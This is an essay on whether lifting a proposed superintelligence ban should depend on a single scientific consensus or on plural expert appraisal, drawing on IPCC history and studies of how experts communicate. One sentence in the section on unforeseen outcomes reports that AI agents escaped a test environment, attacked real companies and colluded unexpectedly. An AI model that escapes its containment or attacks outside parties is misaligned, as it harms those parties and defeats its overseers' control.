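# Scientific consensus or plural mapping: critiques of single-verdict assessment and the lifting of a superintelligence ban

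## Consensus assessment, plural appraisal and the condition for lifting a superintelligence ban

The Statement on Superintelligence is a 30-word public appeal for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. The signatories set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: scientists must broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public must support it. The first condition connects the appeal to an older argument about how scientists should advise governments. Official scientific reviews, above all those on climate change, usually aim at one agreed statement. Some scholars who study these reviews think this aim produces worse advice and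 that experts should instead set out several defensible answers, each with the assumptions behind it. If they are right, the signatories have made lifting the ban depend on a kind of finding that experts should be slow to give.

### The Statement and its lifting condition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of one sentence and a short paragraph of context. The sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong support from the public and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Together, these two requirements form the lifting condition. The context paragraph lists the harms that worry the signatories, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. The statement does not specify which body would assess the consensus, what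 share of experts would count as broad, or how anyone would measure public support.

The first signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Many others came from well outside the field, including Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, Prince Harry, and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* attributes the presence of Bannon and Beck to the organisers' wish to reach Donald Trump's supporters. Within the month the institute counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute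 also released a poll of Americans, which Hardin (2026) reported on its behalf in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In it, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Although the poll was the campaigner's own, it suggests that the idea of waiting for scientists to agree appeals to people who have never had to say what would count as agreement.

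The current number of signatures is uncertain. The Statement's site showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's main site had shown 134,015. The two figures presumably count different things, but neither site explains its figure. Both measure support for a ban, and signing requires no expertise or review of evidence. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) observed of this and similar petitions that a list of supporters cannot substitute for a scientific assessment of the risks.

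Two earlier appeals help to explain the wording. In March 2023 the same institute called on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it, which committed them to no particular policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 Statement between the two. It is more prescriptive than a declaration of priorities, but on his reading it leaves developers free to keep building ordinary AI. Russell went further, calling it "not a ban or even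 a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

Critics quickly objected to the missing detail. Mowshowitz records an exchange in which the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that any workable version of the prohibition would require a global authority with dangerous powers, and that people would not enjoy signing a text that said so. Ball added that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "never". He objected to the clause about waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised, because he had taken the clause as a concession to people like Ball. He agreed that the Statement was not a detailed policy proposal and thought that much work remained. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that campaigners had rightly demanded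 an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison fits the prohibition better than the condition for lifting it, since opponents of child labour did not propose to restore it once experts agreed.

The Statement has no legal force, but legislators have taken up its aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and impose a wider moratorium until the country has established safety regulations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government answered that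 it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament has scheduled the second reading for 13 November 2026, though bills of this type seldom become law. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in a different request, for a global body to oversee AI, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

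The lifting condition has spread, with a small change. A coalition of unions, religious groups and campaign organisations adopted it in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). As worded in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, it requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the 2025 text has "will be done". The older phrase seems to require a forecast of how companies and governments will behave, as well as a judgement about what is technically possible.

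### Scientific assessment and the meanings of consensus

A scientific assessment is an organised expert review of what researchers know about a question, written for decision-makers. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that published its first assessment in 1990. Teams of authors write the chapters, other experts review the drafts, and scientists and government representatives then agree a Summary for Policymakers line by line. For its 2007 assessment, the panel advertised more than 450 lead authors, 800 contributing authors and 2,500 expert reviewers from over 130 countries, all working on "1 report". Authors follow detailed guidelines for expressing how uncertain a finding is. The rules for the summary allow formal minority reports, but participants have rarely used them. The geographer Mike Hulme, whose *Scientific Consensus-seeking*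 is the source for this outline, describes the pursuit of consensus as central to the panel's mission and claim to authority. The IPCC's work is therefore a consensus-seeking assessment, in which authors work towards a statement that all or nearly all of them accept.

Consensus can mean two things even within a single organisation such as the IPCC. As a product, it is the text that everyone can tolerate, which may be little more than the lowest common denominator of their opinions. As a process, it is the negotiation between different readings of theory and evidence that precedes the text. Hulme finds that both observers of the IPCC and participants are unsure which of these its reports represent. Some see the minimum on which the great majority of scientists agree, while others see a way of including controversy so that the report covers the full range of expert opinion. Before the sixth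 assessment, chapter teams received guidance to seek the "full range of views", but it did not explain how. Readers of the finished text cannot easily tell how much argument it took to produce or what was dropped.

Consensus can also be classified by how it forms. The philosopher and sociologist Steve Fuller, whose work Hulme summarises, calls a consensus "essential" when a group arrives at a belief by deliberating together and "accidental" when people who judge independently happen to reach the same belief. A committee report is evidence of essential consensus, and a survey of individual scientists is evidence of accidental consensus.

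Suppose a survey asks 100 experts whether humans could control a proposed AI system, and 90 say yes. Half of the 90 trust its off-switch but think its training method won't work. The other half trust the training method but expect that the system could disable the switch. The survey has found an accidental consensus of 90%. If the experts discussed their reasons, each half might talk the other out of its confidence. But deliberation can also misrepresent what experts believe. Hulme cites the philosopher Margaret Gilbert for the point that what a group believes collectively may differ from the range of beliefs its members hold, so a committee can endorse a sentence that several of its members would have written more cautiously alone.

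The phrase "broad scientific consensus" could mean either kind of agreement, or the result of a vote, which the political scientist David Guston has proposed for scientific assessments. Hulme quotes the sociologist Harry Collins as conceding that "we don't really know what scientific consensus is", and nobody has settled what it would be for a technology that does not yet exist.

### Four states of incomplete knowledge

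Whether experts should agree depends partly on what they don't know. In *Keep it complex*, Andy Stirling (2010) argues that advisers too often treat every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk, and he distinguishes risk from three other states of incomplete knowledge. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains that these states are sorted by how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each.

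Under risk, in this narrow sense, both are reasonably sound. A particular chatbot's error rate on a fixed type of medical question is a matter of risk, because testers can ask it thousands of such questions and count the errors. The estimate holds as long as the model and its users stay much the same. Stirling accepts probabilistic methods for such problems, and his examples include airline safety statistics and the epidemiology of familiar diseases.

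Stirling uses "uncertainty" in the economist Frank Knight's strict sense, for cases where people can name the outcomes but have no sound basis for giving them probabilities. Human extinction caused by AI is such a case. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, in a post that Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reproduces. His figure is a degree of belief, with no past cases to check it against. A minister who hears 10% from one expert and nearly zero from another has no record by which to choose between them, even if, as some statisticians would say, every probability is only a considered degree of belief.

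Ambiguity is a disagreement about which outcomes, options or questions matter, or about how to describe them. The word "safely" in the lifting condition is an example, because the Statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence and loss of dignity alongside extinction. Two experts might agree that humans could always switch a certain system off and that it would put most people out of work, but disagree about whether building it was safe. The definition of superintelligence is also open to dispute. The Statement's signatories define it as outperforming humans at cognitive tasks. The British bill, according to Mondaq, defines it as a system able to do serious damage to national security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities. A system could meet one definition but not the other, and more testing would not show which definition to use.

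Ignorance covers outcomes that nobody has thought of. Stirling's historical example is the damage that halogenated hydrocarbons did to the ozone layer, which was not among the formal risks because chemists had regarded the compounds as inert and benign. A more recent example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, attacked real companies and, in the words of Mondaq, "collaborated in ways their creators did not anticipate". The example is imperfect because somebody outside the company may have thought of a possibility that its engineers missed. It also illustrates a general difficulty with the category, since people can usually identify an instance only afterwards, once the danger is known.

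One question can involve all four states. An assessment of whether superintelligence is controllable might include error rates from tests, guesses about unprecedented events, and a dispute over what control means, and it would also have to allow for surprises. For Stirling, the distinction matters in practice because methods suited to risk lend themselves to a single definitive interpretation, while methods suited to the other states discourage one.

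### Plural and conditional appraisal

Stirling works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people produce scientific knowledge and use it in politics and society. Critics of consensus-seeking within STS argue that an agreed text can hide legitimate disagreement and narrow the choices a government considers. They object to the single verdict, one collective expert finding offered as the answer, such as "this can be done safely".

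Stirling recommends plural and conditional appraisal instead. This means setting out several reasonable interpretations even-handedly and stating the questions, assumptions and values on which each depends. One established method is multicriteria mapping, in which participants score policy options against their own criteria.

Stirling believes governments could still take concrete decisions on such advice, and perhaps take them more efficiently. He reasons from his experience of committees that set standards for toxic substances. Regulators can raise or lower such a standard by degrees and can usually revise it. Other decisions may be harder to base on such advice, however. In 2003 Stirling took part in a British scientific review of genetically modified crops that reported divergent views and gaps in knowledge, and its result was described as "neither a red nor a green light". A ban on superintelligence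 is either in force or lifted, and a government that lifted it by mistake might have no chance to restore it. It remains an open question whether such a yes-or-no decision can rest on advice from experts who decline to give one answer.

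## The case for a scientific consensus

Defenders of consensus start from the fallibility of individual experts. A scientist may misread her data, cling to a theory because she invented it, or depend on a company for her funding. Colleagues who try to break her results will catch many of these faults, so a claim that nearly all of them come to accept has survived more scrutiny than she could give it alone. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes based her defence of scientific authority, *Why Trust Science?* (2019), on this collective checking. She argues that scientists are reliable as a group, provided that the group is diverse and its members criticise one another freely, and not because they are unusually objective people. Hulme summarises her view as being that consensus-making is central to the practice of science. A minister who consults ten experts separately cannot tell their errors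 and biases from their knowledge, but the field can filter out some of those errors and biases before advising her.

*Speaking with one voice for climate science* (Hoppe and Rödder, 2019) reviewed 106 publications on the IPCC and collected the arguments for and against its consensus policy. One argument for the policy compares omitting extreme opinions to excluding outliers from a data set. The comparison is imperfect because an analyst drops an outlying measurement when she suspects a faulty instrument, whereas an outlying expert may have noticed something others missed. Oreskes's argument is stronger because it depends on colleagues having examined the outlier's reasons.

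### A shared starting point for governments

Agreement among experts is also useful in diplomacy. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and the IPCC's first chair, wanted to bring order to what he saw in 1988 as "chaos" in the public perception of climate science. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on physical science, explained the reasoning two years later in the foreword to its first report. He admitted that the report could not accommodate a minority of opinions, but wrote that peer review had helped secure a high degree of consensus and that the assessment was therefore an authoritative statement of the international scientific community's views.

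Governments that distrust one another especially need such a statement, because a ministry that would dismiss a rival country's research finds it harder to dismiss a text that its own officials have approved line by line. The climate scientists Susan Solomon and Martin Manning, whom Hoppe and Rödder quote, thought this approval critical to the report's value because it ensures that all governments accept the key conclusions. The process produced an early estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. According to Hulme, that range "anchored" the scientific terms of the policy debate. Delegates could argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about the physics.

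An international ban on superintelligence would create a similar need, because each participating country would want assurance that the others' scientists had not declared the technology safe in order to get ahead. A finding that experts from all of these countries had accepted would provide that assurance better than a set of national reports with different conclusions.

Such findings take a long time. In *Aspiring to consensus*, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea (2025), traced the panel's statements on human influence over three decades. In 1990 the panel was certain that human emissions were raising greenhouse gas concentrations. Five years later it wrote that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2007 it had very high confidence that human activities had warmed the planet, and in its sixth assessment it called this "unequivocal". The wording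 grew firmer as the evidence did, as defenders of the process would hope.

Skea also quotes IPCC rules that allow more dissent than the phrase "one voice" suggests. Lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. When governments cannot agree to approve a report, the panel must explain the differing views and record them on request. Governments can also object in public without stopping a report. Austria used a footnote in 2007 to reject a sentence about the future share of nuclear power, and in 2018 the United States accepted a report on 1.5 °C of warming while stating that it did not thereby endorse the findings.

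The arrangement sometimes fails. By May 2025 the panel had held three plenary sessions without agreeing on a timetable for its seventh assessment, and at one session governments could not approve the report of the previous session. A body whose finding would end a ban on superintelligence could also stall if it followed the same rules, and a single government that preferred the ban could stall it deliberately.

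### Manufactured doubt

Defenders also value consensus as protection against people who profit from confusion. Such people magnify minor dissent so that a question looks open and action seems premature, a practice known as manufactured doubt. Oreskes and Erik Conway traced it through several American controversies in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Tobacco companies kept alive a dispute over whether smoking caused cancer long after the evidence had settled it. They only needed legislators to think the question was still open. Some of the scientists who helped them later contested the evidence on global warming.

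News reporting can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, whom Hoppe and Rödder quote, complained in 2001 that journalists tried to balance the conclusions of 500 scientists with "a few outlier Ph.D.s". He argued that political leaders turned to bodies such as the IPCC to learn where the consensus really lay. Leaders can then compare a dissenting claim with the published consensus. Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, used the IPCC's consensus in this way shortly before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, when he attacked politicians who presented it as "little more than an unfolding debate".

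This protection is fragile if people take consensus to mean unanimity. Hulme observes that many critics of the IPCC share Houghton's belief that properly conducted science ends in agreement, and so conclude that a single dissenting position discredits the panel. If an assessment reports minority views from the outset, such critics have less to expose.

Companies that expect to lose from climate regulation have a reason to spread doubt about climate science, because doubt delays regulation. Under a superintelligence ban, doubt about safety would keep the ban in place, so a company that wanted to build the system would profit from manufacturing agreement instead. Doubt would benefit determined opponents of AI, or perhaps a developer that had fallen behind and wanted its rivals held back. Requiring broad consensus therefore protects well against lifting the ban too early, but only if governments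 can tell a genuine consensus from a manufactured one.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that experts' agreement gives an outsider who cannot check a claim directly a reason to believe it when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. There are often other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, they may share a bias that keeps leading them astray, or they may have decided to hide their differences. Leading geneticists did this in a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, concealing major disagreements about safe exposure. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

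Miller proposes three conditions that together make these rival explanations unlikely:

- **Social calibration:** the parties use the same standards of evidence, the same formalism, and the same basic scheme of what exists in their field.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** the consensus draws on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree come from different backgrounds and have different interests.

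Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and none requires unanimity. Miller gives the example of 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. If they judge independently, the chance that all 100 accept it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. A rule that required unanimity would therefore reject almost every consensus that real communities form. The arithmetic is the same whether good evidence or a common prejudice made each person likely to accept the claim, so a count of 90 in 100 measures how widespread a belief is but doesn't explain why people hold it.

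The calibration condition rules out agreements that depend on vague words. Miller's example is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where, by one scholar's account, delegates agreed on a text by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Experts could agree on a statement about superintelligence in the same way, by leaving "safely" and "controllably" vague. They need not agree on everything, however. Physicists hold incompatible views about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, but they all use the same mathematics, and Miller thinks this is enough for a genuine consensus about what the mathematics expresses.

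Research on controlling AI has no equivalent common core. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers have not even agreed on which tests of present-day models are sound. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but experts have not agreed on which evaluations qualify. They could probably agree on a narrower, well-calibrated claim, such as that a particular model obeyed a shutdown command in a stated share of trials under an agreed protocol. That claim would fall well short of the finding that the lifting condition requires.

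Consilience rests on the idea that different methods are unlikely to share the same fault. If several kinds of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern probably belongs to the sample. Researchers assessing a proposed superintelligence could likewise combine mathematical arguments about control with behavioural tests and inspection of a model's internal workings. Until a superintelligence exists, though, they could test and inspect only weaker systems. They would have to assume that the results will still hold for a much more capable system, and agreement between the tests and inspections could not check that assumption, because both rely on it.

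Counting the experts who agree can also hide a conflict in their evidence. The 90 experts imagined earlier all called a system controllable, but half trusted only its off-switch and the other half trusted only its training method. Their consensus would fail Miller's condition because their lines of evidence do not even appear to converge.

Diversity matters because scientists can agree for reasons other than knowledge. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both epidemiology and chemistry, but with every study funded by tobacco companies. Knowledge would not be the best explanation of that agreement, even if nobody had found a flaw in any single study. Interests can have this effect without being coordinated. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller attributes the persistence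 of this error to several separate influences: a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from ongoing antacid treatment than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to try to overturn the consensus.

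For superintelligence, the obvious risk is that developers employ or fund many of the people best placed to judge their systems. A credible consensus would need to include researchers from several countries who have no such ties, and it should not depend only on people whose careers rest on the technology being dangerous. Hulme notes a similar tension at the IPCC, where the choice of authors has to balance expertise against nationality and other criteria. The organisers of an AI assessment would face a further difficulty, because excluding industry researchers might exclude much of the relevant knowledge. Choosing participants carefully could reduce the problem, but it would not supply the missing evidence or common standards.

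Miller is explicit that a consensus's failure to meet these conditions is not evidence against the claim. It means only that the agreement adds no further reason to believe it. Experts can still examine the arguments themselves, but the lifting condition has to work for ministers and voters, who mostly cannot. Miller's conditions therefore give defenders of the lifting condition a standard, missing from the Statement on Superintelligence, for deciding which agreements deserve deference. By that standard, a declaration made today that superintelligence would be safe should persuade nobody, however many scientists signed it.

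### A proposal for AI researchers

Bommasani thinks that AI researchers should start building the missing scientific consensus, and that their main conference, the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), should organise the work. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024. He defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, where "rigorous" means transparent, replicable and methodologically sound. In his account, AI policy has many sources of evidence and a few bodies that synthesise it, but no established process for turning it into consensus. He wrote before the United Nations had formed its scientific panel on AI.

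Bommasani argues for the conference on the basis of two properties he thinks any such process needs. It must be legitimate, with scientists as participants and easy entry for other scientists, and it must be credible to outsiders, which requires evidence and freedom from coercion. NeurIPS does well on the first, and its reputation helps with the second. Bommasani concedes, however, that industry has a large presence at the conference and in its leadership, and that the conference depends heavily on industry money. He believes that conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers can manage the problem. Miller's tobacco example suggests a harder test, since a reviewer with a conflict can withdraw from one paper, but when a whole field relies on the same few companies, there is nobody without a conflict to take over.

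Bommasani proposes starting with cheap pilots. A standing working group would work toward agreement year-round, and a special track would invite papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey researchers' opinions. The conference would also hold debates on unresolved questions and poll its members before and after. His model is the IPCC, whose authors reach conclusions through repeated discussion instead of votes. Its scientists can veto a government's edit to the summary if it misstates the science.

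He anticipates the objection that AI researchers are too divided to reach a consensus, and acknowledges that some experts expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027 while others regard it as an important but normal technology. He replies that difficulty is no reason not to try, since climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. He adds that people who disagree fundamentally can still find common ground. For instance, researchers who disagree about the importance of near-term and long-term risks all want better measurement tools. They can also agree on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. In his example, experts have come to accept that they should judge the risk of open AI models by what openness adds to existing dangers, though they still disagree about how much it adds.

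The climate comparison is the least convincing of these replies. Climate scientists were studying a planet that was already warming, and each decade supplied measurements that could settle some of their disputes. The other replies succeed by defending a more modest goal. A community could never establish that superintelligence was controllable without agreeing on how to measure the risk, but it could agree on that and still disagree indefinitely about the answer. Bommasani deliberately favours questions that depend on technical expertise, such as which evaluations to trust and whether laws should single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. Even on computation thresholds, he finds one camp in favour, another against, and a third that would accept them only alongside other measures. He also acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which are the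 subject of the lifting condition. His paper makes a good case for seeking consensus on the tests that would have to come before any verdict on superintelligence, but gives little reason to expect the verdict itself soon.

### Whether visible disagreement weakens trust

Many defenders of consensus also claim that people who see experts disagree will trust them less and withdraw support for action. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, mostly on climate change.

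The largest such test is by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people online and assigned them to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, a second also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither. Before reading anything, 72% of participants underestimated the 97% figure, and the average guess was about 85%.

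Effect sizes in studies like this are usually given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 means that the average reader of the message scored higher than about 68% of the control group. A *d* of 0.02 would put that reader above 51%, when 50% would mean no effect at all. The 97% message had these effects:

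| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

The message corrected people's impressions of what scientists think, shifted their own beliefs slightly, and left their support for public action about the same. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to worry, support for action, or the belief that climate change is a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses with a similar pattern, although some individual American studies did find effects on policy support. People on the political right and people with low trust in climate scientists revised their estimates more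 than others did, probably because their first guesses were further off. This supports the defenders' case, since it counts against the fear that such messages only harden opposition. However, the study used convenience samples, and 68% of participants had degrees. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) used national samples of American adults and found that messages with a number raised estimates of agreement more than messages without one.

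The results fit poorly with the claim that dissent erodes public support. Participants initially believed, on average, that about 15% of climate scientists dissented, and learning that the true share was 3% did not noticeably increase their support for public action. Other researchers have taken the opposite approach and made dissent visible. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen argue, in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), that even modest disagreement can reduce that support. Većkalov and colleagues accept that small amounts of perceived dissent can weaken a message, and suggest that 88% agreement may have been too low to persuade people.

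The experiment closest to the situation in AI is probably *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018). Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agreed, and others that 63% did. Other groups read about high or low agreement on the safety of genetically modified food, or read no message. Participants' beliefs on both subjects shifted with how much they thought scientists agreed, so experts who appear divided are likely to persuade fewer people. But a bare percentage is a poor proxy for plural and conditional appraisal, which would also explain why the experts differ and what each position assumes. Without that explanation, readers can't judge whether the dissent is reasonable.

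Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than scientists fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, using news-style texts on topics including climate change and immigration. Stating uncertainty as a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

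Such averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes older studies in which people read official estimates of environmental health risks. Between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8% and 20% took it as the opposite. In focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information, while more educated women generally wanted to see it. An assessment that reported ranges would probably gain more trust than it lost, but the loss might be among people who already find official science hard to follow.

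None of these studies is about AI, and they differ from the case of superintelligence in important ways. The 97% message was accurate, because between 97% and 99.9% of the peer-reviewed literature supports the finding that humans are changing the climate. Its results therefore show how people respond to a consensus that exists. Nobody could honestly announce a consensus on the safety of superintelligence, so the practical question is how people respond when experts are divided, and there is less evidence on that. The uncertainty experiments tested a single source giving a range around a statistic, which is a much milder admission than saying that experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone. No experiment here measured trust after a declared consensus had turned out to be wrong, which may be the most important case for a decision that might be impossible to reverse.

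Scientists are divided about whether they should speak with one voice. In 2015, Hoppe and Rödder surveyed 138 researchers in a climate consortium in northern Germany (a 54% response rate) and asked whether the IPCC's policy of "speaking with one voice" was appropriate. Half agreed, 27% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know. Support was strongest in the traditional climate sciences, such as meteorology and oceanography, and weakest among economists and social scientists, though there were only 20 of the latter. Hoppe and Rödder suspect that climate scientists like the policy more because they benefit more from the reports. The paper describes its answer scale inconsistently, so the percentages are more reliable than the averages it reports for each discipline.

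Respondents rated the reports more favourably than the policy behind them. Most said the IPCC's assessment of their own field was representative, and 72% found its tone appropriate, while 10% called it too alarmist and 7% too conservative. In addition, 61% said the reports opened up debate in their field, and 7% said the reports narrowed it. This counts against the criticism that consensus closes down discussion, although the question was about debate among researchers, not the options that reach a government.

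## The case against: hidden disagreement and fewer policy options

The researchers who told Hoppe and Rödder that IPCC reports open up debate in their field can read the full chapters, where authors discuss their disagreements at length. Ministers and their staff mostly read the summary. Critics of consensus-seeking think that these readers do not learn where experts disagree, and that they see fewer policies than the evidence would allow. Critics usually make the two claims together, but the evidence for the first is stronger.

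### Agreement for the sake of authority

The philosophers Beatty and Moore (2010) argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity or near-unanimity does harm. Hulme describes the harm as premature agreement, in which experts who want to protect their group's authority announce an agreement they have not reached.

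Suppose a minister will ignore a committee of 20 unless it is unanimous, and three members doubt its main finding. If they say so, the minister will dismiss the whole report, including the parts that all 20 accept. The three therefore have a reason to keep quiet, and their colleagues have a reason to press them to, even if everyone is honest and thinks the doubts are reasonable. The minister cannot tell the resulting report from one by a committee that really agreed, so by insisting on unanimity he has made it nearly useless as evidence. The geneticists who hid their differences over radiation in 1956 were responding to a similar pressure.

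Beatty and Moore think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation improves when the group includes a minority the others cannot dismiss. They propose a different kind of consensus, "deliberative acceptance", which is partly about substance and partly about procedure. It builds on Gilbert's point that a group can accept a view some of its members do not hold. In the committee of 20, the three doubters might agree that the finding should stand as the committee's position because their colleagues had taken their arguments seriously. The report would record that three members still disagreed, so the minister would get both a finding and an accurate account of its support.

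This criticism is therefore compatible with collective findings. It is also an argument about incentives and includes no measure of how often experts give in to them. The lifting condition requires only "broad" agreement, but it sets no threshold, so any dissenter and her colleagues could still suspect that her objection would decide the result.

### Anchoring on earlier figures

People who see one number before estimating another tend to stay close to the first, which psychologists call anchoring. In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and three colleagues applied this idea to climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which the IPCC put at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A US National Academy of Sciences panel had first given that range in 1979, based on a few runs of two climate models. The IPCC kept it in 1990, 1995 and 2001, although the models had changed a great deal. Lahn's *Boundary objects*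 reports that van der Sluijs and his colleagues regarded climate sensitivity as a particularly stable boundary object, meaning a piece of knowledge that people in different lines of work can use for their own purposes. Modellers could use it to compare their models and officials could use it to reason about targets, so both groups had something to lose if it changed.

The range may also have survived because it was right, or because the evidence had not improved enough to narrow it. In 2007 the authors raised the lower end to 2 °C and gave a best estimate of about 3 °C. In 2013 they returned to the old range and declined to give a best estimate, citing "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies", a change that Pearce (2013) noticed at once. Authors firmly anchored to the old range would not have made either change. In 2021 they narrowed the likely range to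 between 2.5 and 4 °C, well inside the original one, so the anchor, if there was one, seems not to have misled anyone badly. But a reader in 2001 who had seen the same figures in three successive assessments would probably have taken the repetition for confirmation, and could not have known how much of it was habit.

### The dispute over sea-level rise

Critics of the IPCC most often cite its 2007 projections of sea-level rise. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the oceans by about 5 metres. It rests on bedrock well below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. In 2001 the panel judged the sheet stable until 2100 and gave a highly uncertain figure for how fast it might disintegrate after that. The following year a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it began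 to flow faster into the sea. Ice-sheet models at the time represented neither the sudden collapse nor the shelf's role in holding back the glaciers.

The models used in the 2007 assessment were therefore known to lack a process that might turn out to matter most. The Summary for Policymakers projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century and labelled this a model-based range that excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. It stated that such changes could increase the rise, but that "there is no consensus on their magnitude". It gave no figure for West Antarctica in either the short or long term. As a result, the top of the published range was lower than in 2001, although scientists now had more reason to worry.

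In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) blamed the emphasis on agreement for fixing numerical estimates of expected outcomes in policymakers' minds, when governments also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. In long extracts reprinted by the environmental news site Grist, they point out that the assessment's authors had alternatives to the models, such as extrapolating from observations or asking experts individually for their estimates. They acknowledge that the chapters discussed the limitations, but found that the caveats became cryptic or disappeared in the summary.

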